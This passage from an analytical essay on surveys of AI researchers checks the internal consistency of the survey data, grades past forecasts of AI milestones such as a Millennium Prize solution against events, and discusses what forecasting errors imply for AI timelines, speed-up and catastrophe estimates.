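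On prior thought, the table that suggests much greater worry among people who had considered the subject doesn't fit the survey's overall results. The 71 and 34 percent who supposedly gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, out of 1,113 people who had thought a lot and 621 who had thought little, would come to

0.71 × 1,113 + 0.34 × 621 ≈ 1,001

people. But only 38 percent of the 2,704 respondents, about 1,028 people, gave even 10 percent or more. The roughly 970 respondents in neither group would then include at most 27 such people, or under 3 percent. Nobody would expect people who had thought a moderate amount to be so much less worried than both other groups.

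The table also conflicts with the published medians in three of its four cells. For example, it shows that 68 percent of those who had thought little gave an *extremely good* outcome more than a 10 percent chance, but their published median is exactly 10 percent. All three conflicts would disappear if those cells showed the share who answered 10 percent or less. That explanation is only a guess, but the 71 percent figure is too unreliable to quote as evidence that reflection makes researchers far more worried. The much smaller difference on the extinction question is more believable.

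### The record on the 2016 and 2022 forecasts

Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers could be bad at predicting AI. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in research, not in forecasting, and Dietterich doubts that most of them did a careful analysis before answering. The survey asked when AI would reach specific milestones, so some of the forecasts can be checked against what happened.

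In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts after ChatGPT appeared. Of the milestones he could score, six came later than researchers had expected, six came earlier, and one, writing high school history essays, came on time in 2023. The 2022 forecasts did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast, and respondents had given eight of them less than a 10 percent chance of coming that early. Some had already happened when the survey went out. An AI system had beaten top poker players in 2019, but respondents expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones within about three months, but respondents had expected those to take four to ten years.

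No 2022 forecast had proved too optimistic by 2023, but none could have, because the earliest median date in that wave was 2024. Any early grading of the 2023 wave has the same problem, because milestones reached earlier than forecast always show up first.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a distance that sounds reasonable, such as five years for a moderately hard task, instead of calculating a date. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical forecast moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if respondents had kept a constant distance from the present. If he is right, the unchanging answers about an intelligence explosion deserve some suspicion as well. In three successive waves, the median probabilities for a tenfold speed-up were 20 and 80 percent. That could reflect a stable opinion, or respondents could just be choosing numbers that sound right for "unlikely soon"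 and "likely eventually."

He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to master tasks and the order in which it did. They expected AI to master the video game Angry Birds first, but it still had not done so when he wrote. The low correlation weakens one of the surveys' more important implications for the explosion argument, that machines will learn to do AI research only after most other work.

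### Mathematics

The clearest failure so far is in mathematics. In 2023 AI Impacts added a milestone about solving "long-standing unsolved problems," such as the Millennium Prize problems. To meet it, a machine given a list of such problems has to solve one "without more input from humans." The combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2050. In the 2024 wave the median was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

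In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations for fluid motion. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, though formal validation could take several years. He reports that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. The condition about human input is harder to check than the mathematics, because readers can't tell from a proof how much people steered the system that found it. But the milestone requires only one solution, and it counts as feasible once a leading lab could build such a system within a year. It would be surprising if every one of the hundreds of solutions had needed human guidance.

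The older milestone about theorems requires AI to prove theorems publishable in top journals "routinely and autonomously." It is stricter in that AI must also come up with the theorems itself. Grace and colleagues' chart of milestones places it between 2042, the date for writing a machine learning paper, and 2047, the date for HLMI. Solving famous problems easily meets the standard of difficulty, and hundreds of solutions suggest that AI can produce proofs routinely. These solutions don't show that AI can choose statements worth proving, although proving an old conjecture usually requires thinking of new intermediate results. The milestone is therefore mostly met, about two decades before the forecast date.

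How bad was the forecast for unsolved problems? An even chance by 2050 is compatible with some chance of success much sooner. If the yearly chance were constant, the probability within three years would be

1 − 0.5^(3/27) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percent. Events with a 7 percent chance do happen, so a single early success would prove little. Hundreds of solutions to hard problems within weeks of it are much more difficult to reconcile with a field that expected the first such success around mid-century.

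Researchers forecast nearer milestones more accurately. According to AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results, respondents expected AI to build a payment-processing website, imitate a new Taylor Swift song and fine-tune a language model by itself within five years, and to write bestselling fiction by about 2030. AI agents now routinely build such websites and fine-tune models, so those forecasts were at most a couple of years too late. Respondents seem to have erred most on intellectually prestigious tasks, which they placed decades away along with other tasks that sound very hard.

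### Other forecasters

Almost everyone else also underestimated AI progress. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most, but he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that in 2025 the most bullish quarter of the experts on the LEAP panel gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the least bullish quarter gave 30 percent.

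Knowing how AI works seems to help, since the experts beat skilled general forecasters. The better record of company leaders is also some reason to regret that ESPAI underrepresented industry researchers, though executives who make public predictions are hardly typical of that group.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, and later raised the estimate to 75 percent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for most 2025 benchmarks were close to the results. Todd points out that most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

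Newer forecasts may also underestimate the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. METR had already measured a task length of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from there, so even at one doubling a year, AI would reach it in 2027.

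### What the errors imply about speed and catastrophe

The forecasts' record so far is a good reason to expect HLMI earlier than 2047, but it doesn't show how much earlier. AI solved an unsolved math problem in a ninth of the expected time. Dividing the 24 years to HLMI by nine gives 2.7 years, or the middle of 2026, and that date has passed without machines that can do every task. Mathematics was a favorable case for AI because it needs no physical work and a machine can check the answers. The arrival of HLMI depends on the slowest task to automate, which may be a physical one such as wiring a house.

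The speed-up question can't be scored until at least two years after HLMI exists. Its medians may be too low, depending on what caused past forecasting errors. Todd blames his own errors partly on giving too little weight to the chance that progress would accelerate further. If ESPAI respondents made the same mistake, they probably underestimate acceleration after HLMI too. If they just misjudged how hard mathematics is for a machine, their error isn't evidence about what would follow HLMI.

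The economic forecasts are evidence in the other direction. AI's abilities have grown faster than nearly everyone expected, but its measured effect on the economy has stayed about as small as forecasters predicted. The speed-up question is about the world's technology, much of which depends on factories, trials and construction. The gap between what AI can do and how fast everything else changes is a reason to doubt a tenfold speed-up within two years, even for someone who now expects HLMI much sooner.

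Estimates of catastrophe are even harder to test. Suppose a researcher in 2023 gave extinction or disempowerment a 5 percent chance within a century, spread evenly over the years. Three years without a catastrophe should lower her estimate only to about 4.9 percent, so neither she nor someone who answered 0.1 percent has learned much from events. Forecasters' accuracy on other questions is also little help in choosing between the two estimates, because accuracy on short-run questions had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk in the 2022 tournament.

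Faster progress can still lead a forecaster to revise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. If a forecaster holds both views and, after the events of 2026, she moves 20 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one, she should raise her overall estimate by 0.2 × 8, or 1.6 percentage points.
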